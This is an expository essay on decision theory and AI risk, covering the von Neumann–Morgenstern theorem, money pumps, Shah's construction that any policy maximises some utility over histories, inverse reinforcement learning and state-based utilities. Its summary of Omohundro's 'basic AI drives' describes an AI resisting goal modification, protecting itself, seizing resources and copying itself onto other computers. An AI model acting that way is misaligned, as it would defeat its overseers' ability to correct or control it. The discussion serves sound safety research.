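# Does intelligence imply goal-directed behaviour? Expected utility over world-histories and over world-states

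## The question and the argument behind it

In discussions of artificial intelligence, goal-directed behaviour means acting to bring about certain outcomes, and changing course when circumstances change. People who worry about advanced AI usually have in mind a system that pursues a goal its builders did not quite intend and is capable enough to achieve it. Whether intelligence by itself implies goal-directed behaviour is partly a question for decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. If it does, any sufficiently intelligent machine will pursue goals, whatever its design. If not, the goals must come from something else, and one can ask what that is and whether builders could leave it out.

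The case for saying that it does is a chain of four premises.

1. An intelligent agent avoids exploitable mistakes. If we could spot such a mistake, so could the agent.
2. An agent that avoids exploitable mistakes maximises expected utility.
3. An agent that maximises expected utility pursues goals.
4. A highly capable agent whose goals are even slightly wrong is dangerous.

So a sufficiently intelligent agent is dangerous unless its goals are almost exactly right. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, set out a similar argument in numbered steps. She was reconstructing what other people seemed to be arguing and did not claim to believe it herself. The phrase "maximises expected utility" ends one premise and begins the next, and the argument holds only if the phrase means the same thing in both.

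### The basic vocabulary

Suppose a courier robot must choose between a bridge and a longer road to deliver a parcel. The road always gets the parcel there by evening. The bridge gets it there by noon with probability 0.8, but with probability 0.2 the bridge is shut and the parcel arrives the next day.

A *world-state* is a snapshot of everything at one moment, such as noon on Tuesday, when the parcel is on the doorstep and the robot is in the street outside. A *history* (also called a trajectory or world-history) is the whole sequence of what the robot observed and did, such as seeing a dry forecast, crossing the bridge and reaching the doorstep. Different histories can lead to the same world-state. The parcel is on the doorstep by Wednesday night whichever route the robot took, and a snapshot from that night looks the same unless something in it, like a timestamp on the label, records the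 past. A *policy* is a rule that gives the robot's action, or the probabilities of its actions, after every possible history, including histories that never occur. Part of a policy might be "Take the bridge if the forecast is dry, and never again once you have found it shut."

An *outcome* is whatever the agent's preferences rank. If the agent cares only about when the parcel arrives, there are three outcomes (noon, evening, next day), and each includes an enormous number of histories. We could instead count every complete history, or every world-state, as a separate outcome. Decision theory leaves this choice open, but it matters a great deal.

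A *lottery* assigns probabilities to outcomes. Taking the bridge is a lottery with 0.8 on noon and 0.2 on the next day; taking the road is a lottery with all the probability on evening. Now score the outcomes: 10 for noon, 7 for evening, 0 for the next day. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of these scores, weighted by probability:

$$EU(\text{bridge}) = 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8, \qquad EU(\text{road}) = 7.$$

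A robot that maximises expected utility takes the bridge. Raise the score for evening to 9 and it takes the road.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes expected utility maximisation as a strategy in which an agent assigns a value to each outcome, works out how probable each outcome is given each available action, and picks the action with the highest average value, weighted by probability. A system that does this using a stored utility function is an explicit maximiser. The mathematics behind premise 2 supports only the weaker claim that an agent chooses *as if* it had done such a calculation, which leaves open what goes on inside the agent.

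### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern (VNM) proved the standard result in the 1940s. They considered an agent with preferences between lotteries and imposed four axioms on those preferences.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
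- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good, by its lights, as B for certain.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when a coin flip might replace both of them with the same third thing.

The theorem is that preferences which meet all four have a numerical representation. There is a function $u$ on outcomes such that the agent prefers a lottery with probabilities $p_i$ to one with probabilities $q_i$ exactly when

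$$\sum_i p_i\,u(o_i) > \sum_i q_i\,u(o_i).$$

The courier example shows where the numbers come from. The best outcome (noon) has a utility of 1 and the worst (next day) has a utility of 0. By continuity, there is some probability of noon at which the robot is indifferent between evening for certain and a gamble between noon and the next day. If that probability is 0.7, evening has utility 0.7. By independence, we can replace "evening" with that gamble in any larger lottery. Every lottery therefore reduces to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the robot prefers the lottery with the larger chance of the best. The road is equivalent to a 0.7 chance of noon, and the bridge to a 0.8 chance. Multiplying these by ten gives the earlier scores.

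The scale of the utility function is arbitrary, because doubling every utility or subtracting a million from each would leave the agent's choices the same. The function is therefore a compact description of the agent's preferences, not a measure of some further thing it wants. It assigns one number to each outcome, and from those numbers we can work out the agent's choice between any two of infinitely many lotteries.

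The theorem also places no restriction on what the preferences are about. A robot that ranks next-day delivery first and noon last satisfies the axioms just as well as a punctual one, and so does a robot that cares only about the colour of the doorstep. If we know that an agent has a utility function, we can infer that its preferences are consistent in the way the axioms require, but not what it prefers.

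Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and the best-known critic of the inference from coherence to goals, uses a thought experiment to show how little the coherence axioms require. Imagine a deterministic universe that an AI can predict perfectly. If the argument that AI is dangerous is sound, it should hold there too. But such a universe has no real gambles, so the axioms about probability add almost nothing, and the rest require little more than that the AI rank outcomes without circular preferences. It would be very strange if that alone implied a threat to humanity, so the argument must depend on some other assumption.

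### Why an agent would obey the axioms

The theorem assumes the axioms and gives no reason to satisfy them. The usual argument for satisfying them is that an agent that violates them will, in some situation, do worse by its own preferences than it could have. Arguments of this type are called coherence arguments, and the simplest is the money pump.

AI Impacts gives an example with fruit. You prefer an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose you would pay one cent to swap a fruit for one you prefer, and you start with an apple and a dollar. I offer you a quince for your apple and a cent, then a pear for the quince and a cent, then an apple for the pear and a cent. You accept each offer and end up with the apple you started with and 97 cents. After thirty-three rounds of these three trades, you have the same apple and one cent.

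Any consistent ranking of the three fruits would have protected you. There are six such rankings, not counting ties, and the argument doesn't favour any of them. It assumes that you care about money, or about something money buys, and that you care which fruit you end up with rather than how you came by it. Someone who enjoys trading fruit in circles doesn't fit the second assumption and has lost nothing.

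Violations of independence are harder to spot. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, works through one in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), adapting a famous puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Offered a certain \$1 million (1A) or a 90% chance of \$5 million (1B), most people take the certain million. Offered a 50% chance of \$1 million (2A) or a 45% chance of \$5 million (2B), most people take the \$5 million gamble. No utility function fits both choices. Write $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_5$ for the utilities of nothing, \$1 million and \$5 million. Choosing 1A over 1B means

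$$u_1 > 0.9\,u_5 + 0.1\,u_0.$$

Halve both sides and add $0.5\,u_0$ to each:

$$0.5\,u_1 + 0.5\,u_0 > 0.45\,u_5 + 0.55\,u_0.$$

But that is a preference for 2A over 2B.

Yudkowsky turns this into a loss by imagining a switch with two positions, A and B, currently at A. He is about to flip a coin. If it lands heads, you get nothing. If it lands tails, you play 1A or 1B, depending on the switch. Before the flip, you therefore face the same odds as in 2A, and since you prefer 2B, you pay a penny to move the switch to B. The coin lands tails. You now have a 90% chance of \$5 million when you could have had \$1 million for certain, so you pay another penny to move the switch back. You have lost two cents, and the switch is at A again.

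The theorem and the money pumps together support premise 2. The theorem shows that an agent's choices fit a utility function if they satisfy the axioms. The pumps show how an agent that violates the axioms exposes itself to losses, though it is disputed whether every one of the four axioms has a convincing pump. Neither shows that the agent wants anything in particular, or that it wants anything at all in the ordinary sense.

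### What Omohundro and Yudkowsky claimed

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) gave an early and influential account of how a harmless-looking goal could lead to harmful behaviour. He defines "drives" as tendencies that a sufficiently advanced AI will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He argues that goal-seeking systems will first have drives to model their own operation and improve themselves. Systems that improve themselves will then be driven to clarify their goals, express them as utility functions and approximate the rational agent of economics. Finally, they will be driven to protect their utility functions from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources.

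The argument starts with goals and introduces utility functions later. Omohundro (2008) uses the term "artificial intelligence" for a system of any design, provided it has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. His conference talk, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), starts the same way. In it he warned that a sufficiently powerful chess-playing machine would break into other computers and copy itself to serve its goal of playing chess. He said he didn't care whether the system consisted of neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, since any of them would face the same pressures if given a goal.

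So Omohundro put goals into the definition rather than deriving them from intelligence. That is a good way to set up a paper about what goal-seeking machines would do, but it can't help settle whether a very capable machine has to seek goals.

Yudkowsky's case is less clear. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which he wrote for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, centres on a hospital administrator called Robert, who has \$100 million to spend and wants to save as many lives as he can. If Robert can't save more people by moving the money around, then (leaving aside options too large for his budget) his choices must fit some consistent price for a life, such as \$500,000. He funds whatever saves lives for less than that and turns down whatever costs more. Yudkowsky notes that Robert may never have thought of a price and might be appalled by the idea. He also notes that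 the consistent price follows from the assumption that Robert wants to save lives, and that logic alone doesn't show he must want this.

At the end of the essay, though, Yudkowsky turns to machines. He asks what properties a sufficiently advanced machine intelligence would, by default, appear to us to have if we couldn't see it running around in circles. His answer is probabilities, utility functions and expected utility. He explicitly assumed that Robert wants to save lives, but he leaves unstated the corresponding assumption that the machine is trying to get something.

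Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* explains in more detail why real agents would come to look like this. It argues that incoherence shows up as visible waste, such as spending \$150 on three taxi rides round the San Francisco Bay and ending up where you began. Whatever process is improving the agent will tend to remove such waste, whether that process is reinforcement learning (training by reward), programmers who dislike seeing money thrown away, or the agent's own efforts to modify itself. This can happen without any use of the axioms. Since perfect coherence would take far too much computation, the text claims only that humans will not be able to predict any large and specific incoherence in the agent, because an incoherence simple enough for us to foresee would be simple enough for the agent to fix.

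The argument has substantial caveats: some designs may escape it, there may be a better decision theory that is still undiscovered, and a safe way of developing AI shouldn't depend on advanced agents being coherent. These caveats suit a prediction about what optimisation does to agents, which is what the argument is, rather than a theorem. It supports premises 1 and 2 but doesn't address premise 3.

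### The dispute over Yudkowsky's meaning

Shah, whose objection both Grace and AI Impacts take as their starting point, read Yudkowsky as claiming that if you know an agent is intelligent, you can infer that it maximises expected utility. He thought the claim was meant to support a further argument that if mathematics fixes everything about a superintelligent agent except its utility function, designers can influence only the utility function, and any safety proposal that works on something else can be dismissed. On this reading, the step from maximising expected utility to pursuing dangerous goals describes what happens by default and is not meant as a proof, so a sufficiently clever choice of utility function might avoid it. Shah objected that the inference from intelligence to expected utility is true but empty, because any behaviour fits some utility function.

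Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to these debates, objected that Yudkowsky had explicitly denied this. Arbital includes the caveat that a "cognitively powerful" agent might not be highly optimised. Someone might build a powerful system by running known algorithms with a lot of computing power, then prevent it from modifying itself or creating other agents. The result might be both intelligent and visibly incoherent. Arbital's companion page, *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, explains why Yudkowsky thought this would be hard to arrange. Strong optimisation could come from the process that produces the agent or from the agent's later work on itself, and someone would have to block both. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had given a 75% probability that an agent powerful enough to matter to humanity's survival will have gone through strong, general optimisation.

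Shah became less confident in his reading, though he said he would still bet on it at even odds. He also said he didn't know what "optimised" meant. In the ordinary sense he would have gone above 95%, since nobody finds a powerful agent by accident. But in that sense the supposed counterexample, a known algorithm run with a lot of computing power, also looks highly optimised, since Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths, for example, is about as optimised as a procedure can be.

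Yudkowsky's claim can also be read as conditional. On this reading, if an agent is goal-directed, then it must maximise expected utility, and so expected utility is the right mathematics for thinking about such agents. This fits Robert very well, and it fits Omohundro, who also began with goals. It fits less well with the question about machine intelligence at the end of the essay, which omits the "if". The most likely explanation is that Yudkowsky took it for granted that a powerful AI would be trying to achieve something and saw no need to argue for it. A reader who didn't share that assumption could easily think that the theorems had established it. Shah thought the mistake needed correcting whoever had made it, since plenty of people in AI safety seemed to believe it.

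Shah proposed separating two claims. The first is that if you know a system is intelligent, and know nothing else about it or the world, you can conclude that it pursues goals. The second is that people will build goal-directed systems because of what they want from AI and how they make it. Shah rejects the first claim and thinks the second is probably true.

The two claims need different kinds of support. A theorem could in principle establish the first, which would then hold for every possible design. The second depends on facts about engineers, customers and training methods, which could turn out otherwise or be changed on purpose. The two are easy to confuse. For example, if someone describes a machine that understands the world extremely well but only twitches, a natural reply is that nobody would ever build it. Shah fully agrees, but points out that this is a fact about the people who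 build machines.

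## Any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories

Shah rejects the inference from intelligence to goals because of a short construction he published in 2018. For any agent whose whole policy we know, we can write down a utility function that the agent maximises. This holds whether the agent is a superb planner, a thermostat, or a machine that always does the opposite of what it did last time.

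### The construction

For every history $h$ and every action $a$ the agent could take next, define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after } h, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and add up the scores over time. The agent gets a point whenever it does what it was going to do anyway.

Suppose the agent acts $T$ times. Each step adds at most 1, so no history can score more than $T$. An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, however the world responds, so its expected utility is $T$, the maximum. A policy with some chance of acting differently has the same chance of scoring at most $T-1$, so its expected utility is lower. If the agent acts forever, the sum is infinite, but multiplying the score at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, makes the total finite, and the same argument works.

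The proof assumes nothing about the environment or what the actions do, so it covers both deterministic and stochastic worlds.

Suppose the courier robot has one delivery on Monday and one on Tuesday, and can take the bridge (B) or the road (R) each day. If we ignore what it observes, a history is a list of the routes it has taken. Its policy is to take the bridge on Monday and the road on Tuesday, whichever route it took on Monday. All the utilities are listed below.

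| Day | History so far | Action | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | none | bridge | 1 |
| Monday | none | road | 0 |
| Tuesday | bridge | bridge | 0 |
| Tuesday | bridge | road | 1 |
| Tuesday | road | bridge | 0 |
| Tuesday | road | road | 1 |

The four complete histories therefore score

$$U(BR) = 1+1 = 2, \quad U(BB) = 1+0 = 1, \quad U(RR) = 0+1 = 1, \quad U(RB) = 0+0 = 0.$$

The highest-scoring history is bridge then road, which is what the robot does. The last two rows of the table apply only if the robot departs from its policy on Monday. If someone forces it onto the road that day, it can still get the highest score available by taking the road again on Tuesday, as the policy prescribes.

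The parcel isn't in the table, so a robot that drove the same routes without it would maximise the same function. The robot has eight possible policies (two choices at each of three points), and we can make a table for any of them by rearranging the ones and zeros.

The VNM theorem allows such a utility function because it doesn't restrict what counts as an outcome. The explanation may still seem circular, since we derived the function from the behaviour and then used it to explain the same behaviour.

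### A flaw and its repair

The proof assumed that the number of steps is fixed or that the agent acts forever. David Krueger, who co-wrote the paper that Shah cites for the construction, pointed out that the proof can fail if episodes end early.

Suppose the robot's policy is to drive to the scrapyard on Monday, which ends the episode. If the robot were still at work on Tuesday and Wednesday, its policy would be to take the road both days, after which the episode ends anyway. If the robot obeys the policy on Monday, it scores 1 in total. If it makes a delivery on Monday instead, it scores 0 that day but can then obey the policy twice, for a total of 2. So the policy doesn't maximise the utility function that we built from it, because that function rewards staying in operation.

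Shah accepted the point and said he had been assuming an endless run, where the construction works as stated. Krueger fixes the finite case by giving the agent 0 at every step after it first departs from the policy. Skipping the scrapyard then scores $0+0+0=0$, against 1 for obeying. In the general proof, an obedient agent and one that departs from the policy at some point have the same histories and scores until the first departure. From then on the disobedient agent scores 0, while the obedient one gets at least the point for that step.

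The repaired version, which rewards whole histories instead of single actions, appears in the paper that Shah cites, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). The paper proposes training AI systems on a reward function learned from human feedback, and uses this example to show that a suitable reward function exists in principle. Let $H$ be the set of histories in which the system behaves as its users intend, and reward the system every few steps if and only if its history so far is in $H$. Leike and colleagues call the example trivial, and add that in practice a model might not be able to represent such a function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data, or generalise correctly from what it had learned. They found it encouraging that a reward function can pick out exactly the behaviour we want, but Shah points out that a reward function can pick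 out any other behaviour just as easily.

A small drawback of this repair is that after one departure from the policy every continuation scores 0, so the function no longer ranks any action above another. In the original table, a robot that had wrongly taken the road on Monday still did better by following its policy on Tuesday. We can keep this feature by instead subtracting 1 from every entry in that table, so that obeying scores 0 and departing scores $-1$. Going to the scrapyard then scores 0, and skipping it scores $-1+0+0=-1$. The highest possible total is 0, and the policy always gets it, however long the episode lasts. The subtraction removes the reward for prolonging the episode when histories differ in length, and leaves their ranking unchanged when they are all the same length.

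### Policies that toss coins

The construction so far assumes that the policy picks one action after each history. But a policy can also give probabilities, and Leike and colleagues define it that way. Suppose that after some history the robot takes the bridge with probability $p$ and the road otherwise. Write $V_B$ and $V_R$ for the expected totals if it takes the bridge or the road and then carries on. Its expected utility is

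$$EU(p) = p\,V_B + (1-p)\,V_R.$$

This is linear in $p$. If $V_B$ is larger, the best choice is $p=1$, and if $V_R$ is larger, it is $p=0$. A value in between can be optimal only when $V_B = V_R$, and then every value of $p$, including 0 and 1, is equally good. So a randomising policy can be optimal for a utility function, but never the only optimal policy.

We can adapt the indicator function by giving 1 to every action that the policy takes with positive probability. A robot that takes the bridge 30% of the time then scores 1 at every step and is optimal. But a robot that always takes the bridge is also optimal, as is one that decides by tossing a fair coin. We can learn from the function which actions the robot might take, but not how often it takes them.

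The claim that any behaviour maximises some utility function is also true of randomising agents, but in a weaker sense. The difference is small in practice, because most software computes its "random" numbers deterministically from a starting value called a seed. If we count the seed as part of the history, the policy is deterministic again and the original construction applies.

A constant utility function, which gives every history the same score, is an even simpler way to fit any policy. Every policy is then optimal, whether or not it randomises, so we don't need the indicator function to show that every agent maximises some utility function. With the indicator function, if the policy is deterministic, any different behaviour scores strictly less. One could reasonably exclude constant functions because an agent indifferent to everything has no preferences to satisfy, but that objection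 doesn't apply to the indicator function.

### Why the theorem still has content

Even if every policy maximises some utility function, the VNM theorem has content, because it constrains choices between lotteries. A record of one deterministic course of events contains no such choices.

Even without lotteries, we can learn little about the robot's preferences from a record of what it did. The courier's four histories form six pairs, so if the robot has a strict preference within each pair, there are $2^6=64$ possible sets of preferences. Transitivity excludes 40 of these, leaving 24, one for each way of ranking four things. But suppose we know only that the robot took the bridge and then the road. At most this shows that it ranks BR above the other three histories, which could be in any order, so at least six transitive rankings fit the record. The same would be true of any other history,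 so no single history can conflict with all 24 rankings.

The fruit trader from the money pump escapes in the same way if outcomes are histories. She first chooses between keeping an apple and a dollar, and having a quince and 99 cents after one swap. When she is next offered a quince for an apple, she has already made three swaps and has 97 cents left. Her preferences over fruit are circular, but her preferences over histories are not, because she never faces the same alternatives twice.

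Gambles impose further constraints. Suppose the robot prefers BR to RR when each is certain, but prefers RR when a coin toss might replace either with BB. That violates independence, so no assignment of utilities to the four histories can fit both preferences. To discover the violation, we would have to offer the robot both choices and see what it picked.

The theorem also helps an agent decide what to do. Shah says he does some things differently because he knows about coherence arguments, but he objects to using the theorem to infer an unfamiliar agent's goals.

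### What the system would have done

One critic replied that we often know much more about a system than a single record of its behaviour. We may know its full counterfactual behaviour, meaning what it would have done in situations that didn't arise. A programmer can save a copy of the courier's software on Monday morning and run it repeatedly, offering it a different pair of itineraries each time. Suppose it picks BR over BB, BB over RR, and RR over BR. The same program made all three choices from the same starting condition, and no utility function on the four itineraries fits them. On this view, the claim that "all behaviour can be rationalised as expected utility maximisation" is badly misleading, because a system's full behaviour can violate the axioms.

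Shah conceded that expected utility maximisation isn't an empty condition once we know how an agent would behave in counterfactual situations. He said this might mean that coherence arguments do imply goal-directed behaviour in some sense. He was willing to retitle his essay to deny only that coherence arguments imply AI risk, and thought the essay would be effectively the same. The argument he was attacking starts from the fact that an AI is intelligent, and we can't work out its counterfactual choices from that alone. If someone tests a particular system and finds that its choices are coherent across many situations, the evidence for coherence comes from the tests rather than from the system's intelligence.

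The concession is also limited, because even with counterfactual evidence we still have to decide what counts as the same outcome. A policy already specifies what the robot would do in histories that never occur, and the indicator function fits all of those choices too. The programmer's test finds a cycle only if we describe each itinerary the same way whatever the alternative was. If the robot can see which pair it has been offered, and we count that observation as part of the history, then "BR when the alternative was BB" and "BR when the alternative was RR" are different outcomes, so the cycle disappears and the indicator function fits again.

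For most real systems that decision is easy. The critic's example was the bacterium *E. coli* swimming in search of food. It has limited resources, and if we assume that it uses them efficiently, coherence theorems yield real predictions about how it will swim. If the predictions were wrong, we would learn something about the bacterium or the selection pressures on it. Shah agreed that when we study a particular organism or program, it is often obvious what counts as a resource, and that the theorems then have content. The critic still worried that many readers had come away from Shah's essay thinking that coherence arguments are much harder to apply to real systems than they are.

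### Reading goals off behaviour

Machine learning researchers had met the same difficulty earlier, in practical work. Reinforcement learning produces behaviour from a reward function, and inverse reinforcement learning is the reverse problem of inferring the reward function from behaviour. Solving it would be useful, for example, for teaching a machine a skill by demonstration when nobody can write down exactly what makes a performance good.

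In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and described every reward function that would make it so. They found a large set of these functions, a problem they call degeneracy. A reward of zero everywhere, which is again the constant utility function, meets all the constraints, as Mario Martin notes in a university lecture on their method.

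Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out the zero reward, under which all policies score the same. It doesn't by itself rule out the indicator function if the reward can depend on actions, because every departure from the policy then loses a full point. Ng and Russell describe their criteria as heuristics. They are sensible, but they are a way of choosing among rewards that all fit the behaviour.

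Stronger assumptions about the agent can help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that an observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, from agents with *entropy regularisation*, which get a bonus for keeping their choices unpredictable. The bonus makes the agent's objective nonlinear in probabilities, so a randomising policy can be uniquely best, and how often the agent takes an action is evidence of how good the action is. The observer needs demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount rates, or in environments that differ enough, and she needs to know that the agent turns rewards into behaviour in this way.

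Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what we can infer about what an agent wants if we don't know how good it is at getting it. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. An observer sees the policy $\pi = p(R)$, but not $p$ or $R$. To make the inference as easy as possible, they assume the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly.

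The observer still can't work out $R$, because for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. Shah's construction shows that every policy maximises some utility function, and if we also allow the agent to make mistakes, every policy is compatible with every utility function.

The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair $(p,R)$ by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They then consider three pairs that fit any policy $\pi$:

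- a planner that always outputs $\pi$, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes whichever action has the *lowest* immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

The second pair is Shah's construction. All three are absurd as accounts of what a person wants, but all three are simple. Suppose we have a program for the true pair $(p,R)$. We can get $\pi$ by applying $p$ to $R$, and then build any of the absurd pairs from $\pi$ with a few more lines of code. If those lines have length at most $c$, then

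$$K(\text{absurd pair}) \le K(p,R) + c,$$

where $K$ is complexity. The same is true if we start from the simplest pair that fits the policy, so the absurd pairs are always close to the minimum.

This also answers a worry about the size of Shah's table. A robot with two actions and 300 steps has $2^{300}-1$ decision points, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Krueger made a related argument that a policy that is effectively random over histories would need a lookup table too large to exist, so the machines we can build must be more orderly. Shah agreed with the broader point, but noted that random behaviour is easy to get by connecting a random number generator to a motor. Still, if a machine is small enough to build, a program of manageable size can compute its policy. The indicator function can then run that program and give a point when the action matches what the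 machine would do.

Choosing the simplest explanation also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. For any planner and reward $(p,R)$, we can flip the sign of the reward and have the planner flip it back. The behaviour stays the same, and the program is barely longer. For example, someone who loses a game of chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Both explanations fit every move equally well and are about equally long.

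Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the decomposition we would call reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. This is the weakest part of their paper. They point out that a full account of human bias would need a great deal of detail, such as why an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and that philosophers and economists have failed to find a simple theory of human rationality. But even if all this is true, a person's actual goals and habits of thought may still be the simplest explanation of their behaviour, since the behaviour is complicated too. The laws of physics are also complicated and incompletely known, and few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding them.

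The argument from reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture. It allows the versions to differ by a few bits in program length, and a strict follower of Occam's razor could choose the shorter one. However, which version is shorter can depend on the programming language, and it would be odd for the choice of language to settle whether someone wanted to win at chess. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must rely on shared assumptions when they judge each other's aims, because their judgements often agree and observation alone can't explain that agreement.

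### What follows for the inference

Let $M$ be the claim that an agent maximises the expectation of some utility function over histories, and let $G$ be the claim that it is goal-directed. $M$ is true of every agent, so its probability is 1 whether or not $G$ is true. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(G \mid M) = \frac{P(M \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(M)} = P(G).$$

Learning $M$ should leave us exactly as confident as before that the agent has goals.

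Premise 2 in the argument from intelligence to danger is that an agent which avoids exploitable mistakes maximises expected utility. If that means $M$, the premise is true, but it is equally true of agents that make nothing but mistakes. Premise 3 then becomes the claim that every agent pursues goals. Premise 4, that slightly wrong goals are dangerous, is also less convincing if "goals" means any utility function over histories. Suppose a programmer swaps the two entries in the courier's table for Tuesday after the bridge. The utility function is now slightly wrong, so the robot takes the bridge on Tuesday. Shah's example is a function that wrongly gives a 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe.

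The premises about goals and danger are much more plausible if the utility function is about something like where parcels end up or how much money the agent has. But then premise 2 has to imply that the agent has a utility function of this kind, and the indicator construction shows that it doesn't without a further assumption about what the agent cares about.

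## What counts as an outcome: world-states, histories and the options between

Coherence rules out no behaviour if an agent can have preferences about anything in its history. The obvious fix is to restrict what its preferences can be about, and most people who use coherence arguments seem to have some restriction in mind. One commenter on Shah's essay pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples all concern world-states, and thought Shah was attacking a claim nobody had intended. Shah agreed, but objected that people talk as if the restriction to states came from the VNM theorem, when it comes from intuition.

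### Two definitions and a traveller

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, spelled out the two options in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He started from a gap in Yudkowsky's argument, which is about what agents visibly do over time, while the VNM axioms constrain an agent's preferences between hypothetical lotteries at a single moment. To apply the axioms to behaviour, we have to decide what an agent is choosing between whenever it acts.

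It might be choosing between lotteries over states. In that case, Ngo counts an agent as coherent if we can give each state $s$ a fixed value $v(s)$ such that the agent always takes the action with the highest expected total, where

$$V(s) = v(s) + \max_a \mathbb{E}\,[V(s') \mid s, a].$$

The total for a state is its own value plus the expected total of the best course of action from there. The past matters only as evidence about the present or the future.

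The agent might instead be choosing between lotteries over whole trajectories. Only one trajectory ever happens, and the agent's preferences about the future may depend on the past in any way.

Ngo considers a traveller who pays \$50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, \$50 to go on to Berkeley, and \$50 to return to San Francisco. Suppose she could have stayed put at any point, and that a day in each city has a fixed value for her. Going to her favourite city and staying there would be at least as good, because the average of three values can't exceed the largest, and it would save her at least one fare. No fixed values make the round trip worth paying for, so she is incoherent if her preferences are over states. She may be perfectly coherent if they are over trajectories, because she may just prefer lives that include a circular tour of the Bay Area. Yudkowsky uses a trip like this as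 an example of incoherence, so Ngo infers that he can't have been thinking of trajectories.

The traveller could also say that her tastes changed on the way. Ngo notes that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. He doesn't put much weight on this, since an agent that is better at getting what it wants has more to lose if its wants change. Another commenter thought even Ngo's limited point was wrong, because an agent that foresaw the change could make a bargain with its future self that left both better off.

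### How much the restriction removes

Suppose a robot makes ten moves, each to the left or the right, and the state records only how many were to the right. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ histories but only 11 final states. Five right moves can happen in 252 ways, but none or ten can each happen in only one. A utility function over histories consists of 1,024 numbers, while one over final states consists of 11. If ties are excluded, there are about 40 million ways to rank the final states, while the number of ways to rank the histories has 2,640 digits.

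If utility can depend only on the final state, we can no longer use the function that gives the robot a point for doing whatever it was going to do anyway. If the robot alternates left and right, that function has to score its history above the other 251 histories with five right moves, but a function of the final state gives all 252 the same score.

The restriction rules out less than we might expect from the numbers. If we watch the robot once and it finishes with five right moves, we can explain this by giving five the highest utility, and we could do the same for any other total. To show that the robot's choices are inconsistent, we need to know what it would have done in other circumstances.

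For example, suppose the robot's policy is that the last move always repeats the first. If five of its first nine moves are to the right, it can finish on five or six. It finishes on six if its first move was to the right, and on five if its first move was to the left. The state before the last move is the same in both cases, so five and six must have the same utility. The same argument applies to any total from one to eight after nine moves, so every final total from one to nine must have the same utility. A utility function over final states can fit this robot only if the robot is indifferent between nine of the eleven possible final totals.

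### Goals that no snapshot contains

So the restriction to states has some content. Unfortunately it also excludes many goals that people actually have.

Ngo imagines an author who wants to write a timeless book, one that finds at least one reader in each of the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world shows whether she has succeeded, because the evidence of earlier readers may be missing or fake. Shah suggested to him another example, a musician who wants to play the whole of a great song. She wouldn't be satisfied with playing the final note while falsely believing that she had played the rest. Keeping a promise also depends on the past. If I give you £20 today, I keep a promise only if I had promised you the money earlier; otherwise it is a present.

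Ngo thinks that people who care about following moral rules or acting virtuously are better described as caring about trajectories than about states, and that almost everyone reasons this way some of the time. He also mentions Eric Drexler's proposal to build advanced AI as a collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. A finished translation doesn't show whether the translator took a minute or took over a data centre for a year. Restricting goals to states would therefore exclude some of the goals that a cautious engineer would most like an AI to have.

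One reply is that this matters less for ambitious agents. The more distant an agent's goal is, the more its actions are only means to that goal, and the less we should expect the agent to care about how it gets there. That seems right but incomplete, because the thousand-year book is a very distant goal and still isn't a preference about any one moment.

### States that store their past

We can bring each of these goals back by putting a record in the snapshot. An electricity meter shows how much the translator used, and a recording shows whether the musician played the whole song. In general, let the state at time $t$ be a pair $(s_t, h_t)$, where $s_t$ is the old snapshot and $h_t$ is the history so far. For any utility function $U$ over histories, define

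$$u(s_t, h_t) = U(h_t).$$

Now $u$ is a utility function over states, and it gives the same ranking as $U$. Researchers call this state augmentation. If the robot with ten moves carries a list of them, it has 1,024 possible final states instead of 11, and a utility function over states can again reward it for whatever it does.

Whether a preference is "about states" depends on how much detail the states include, and real snapshots include a lot. Ngo points out that the traveller never gets back to quite the same San Francisco. She is older, has new memories and may have caught the sun. If we count these differences, she never faces the same options twice, so she escapes in the same way as the fruit trader, even with preferences over states.

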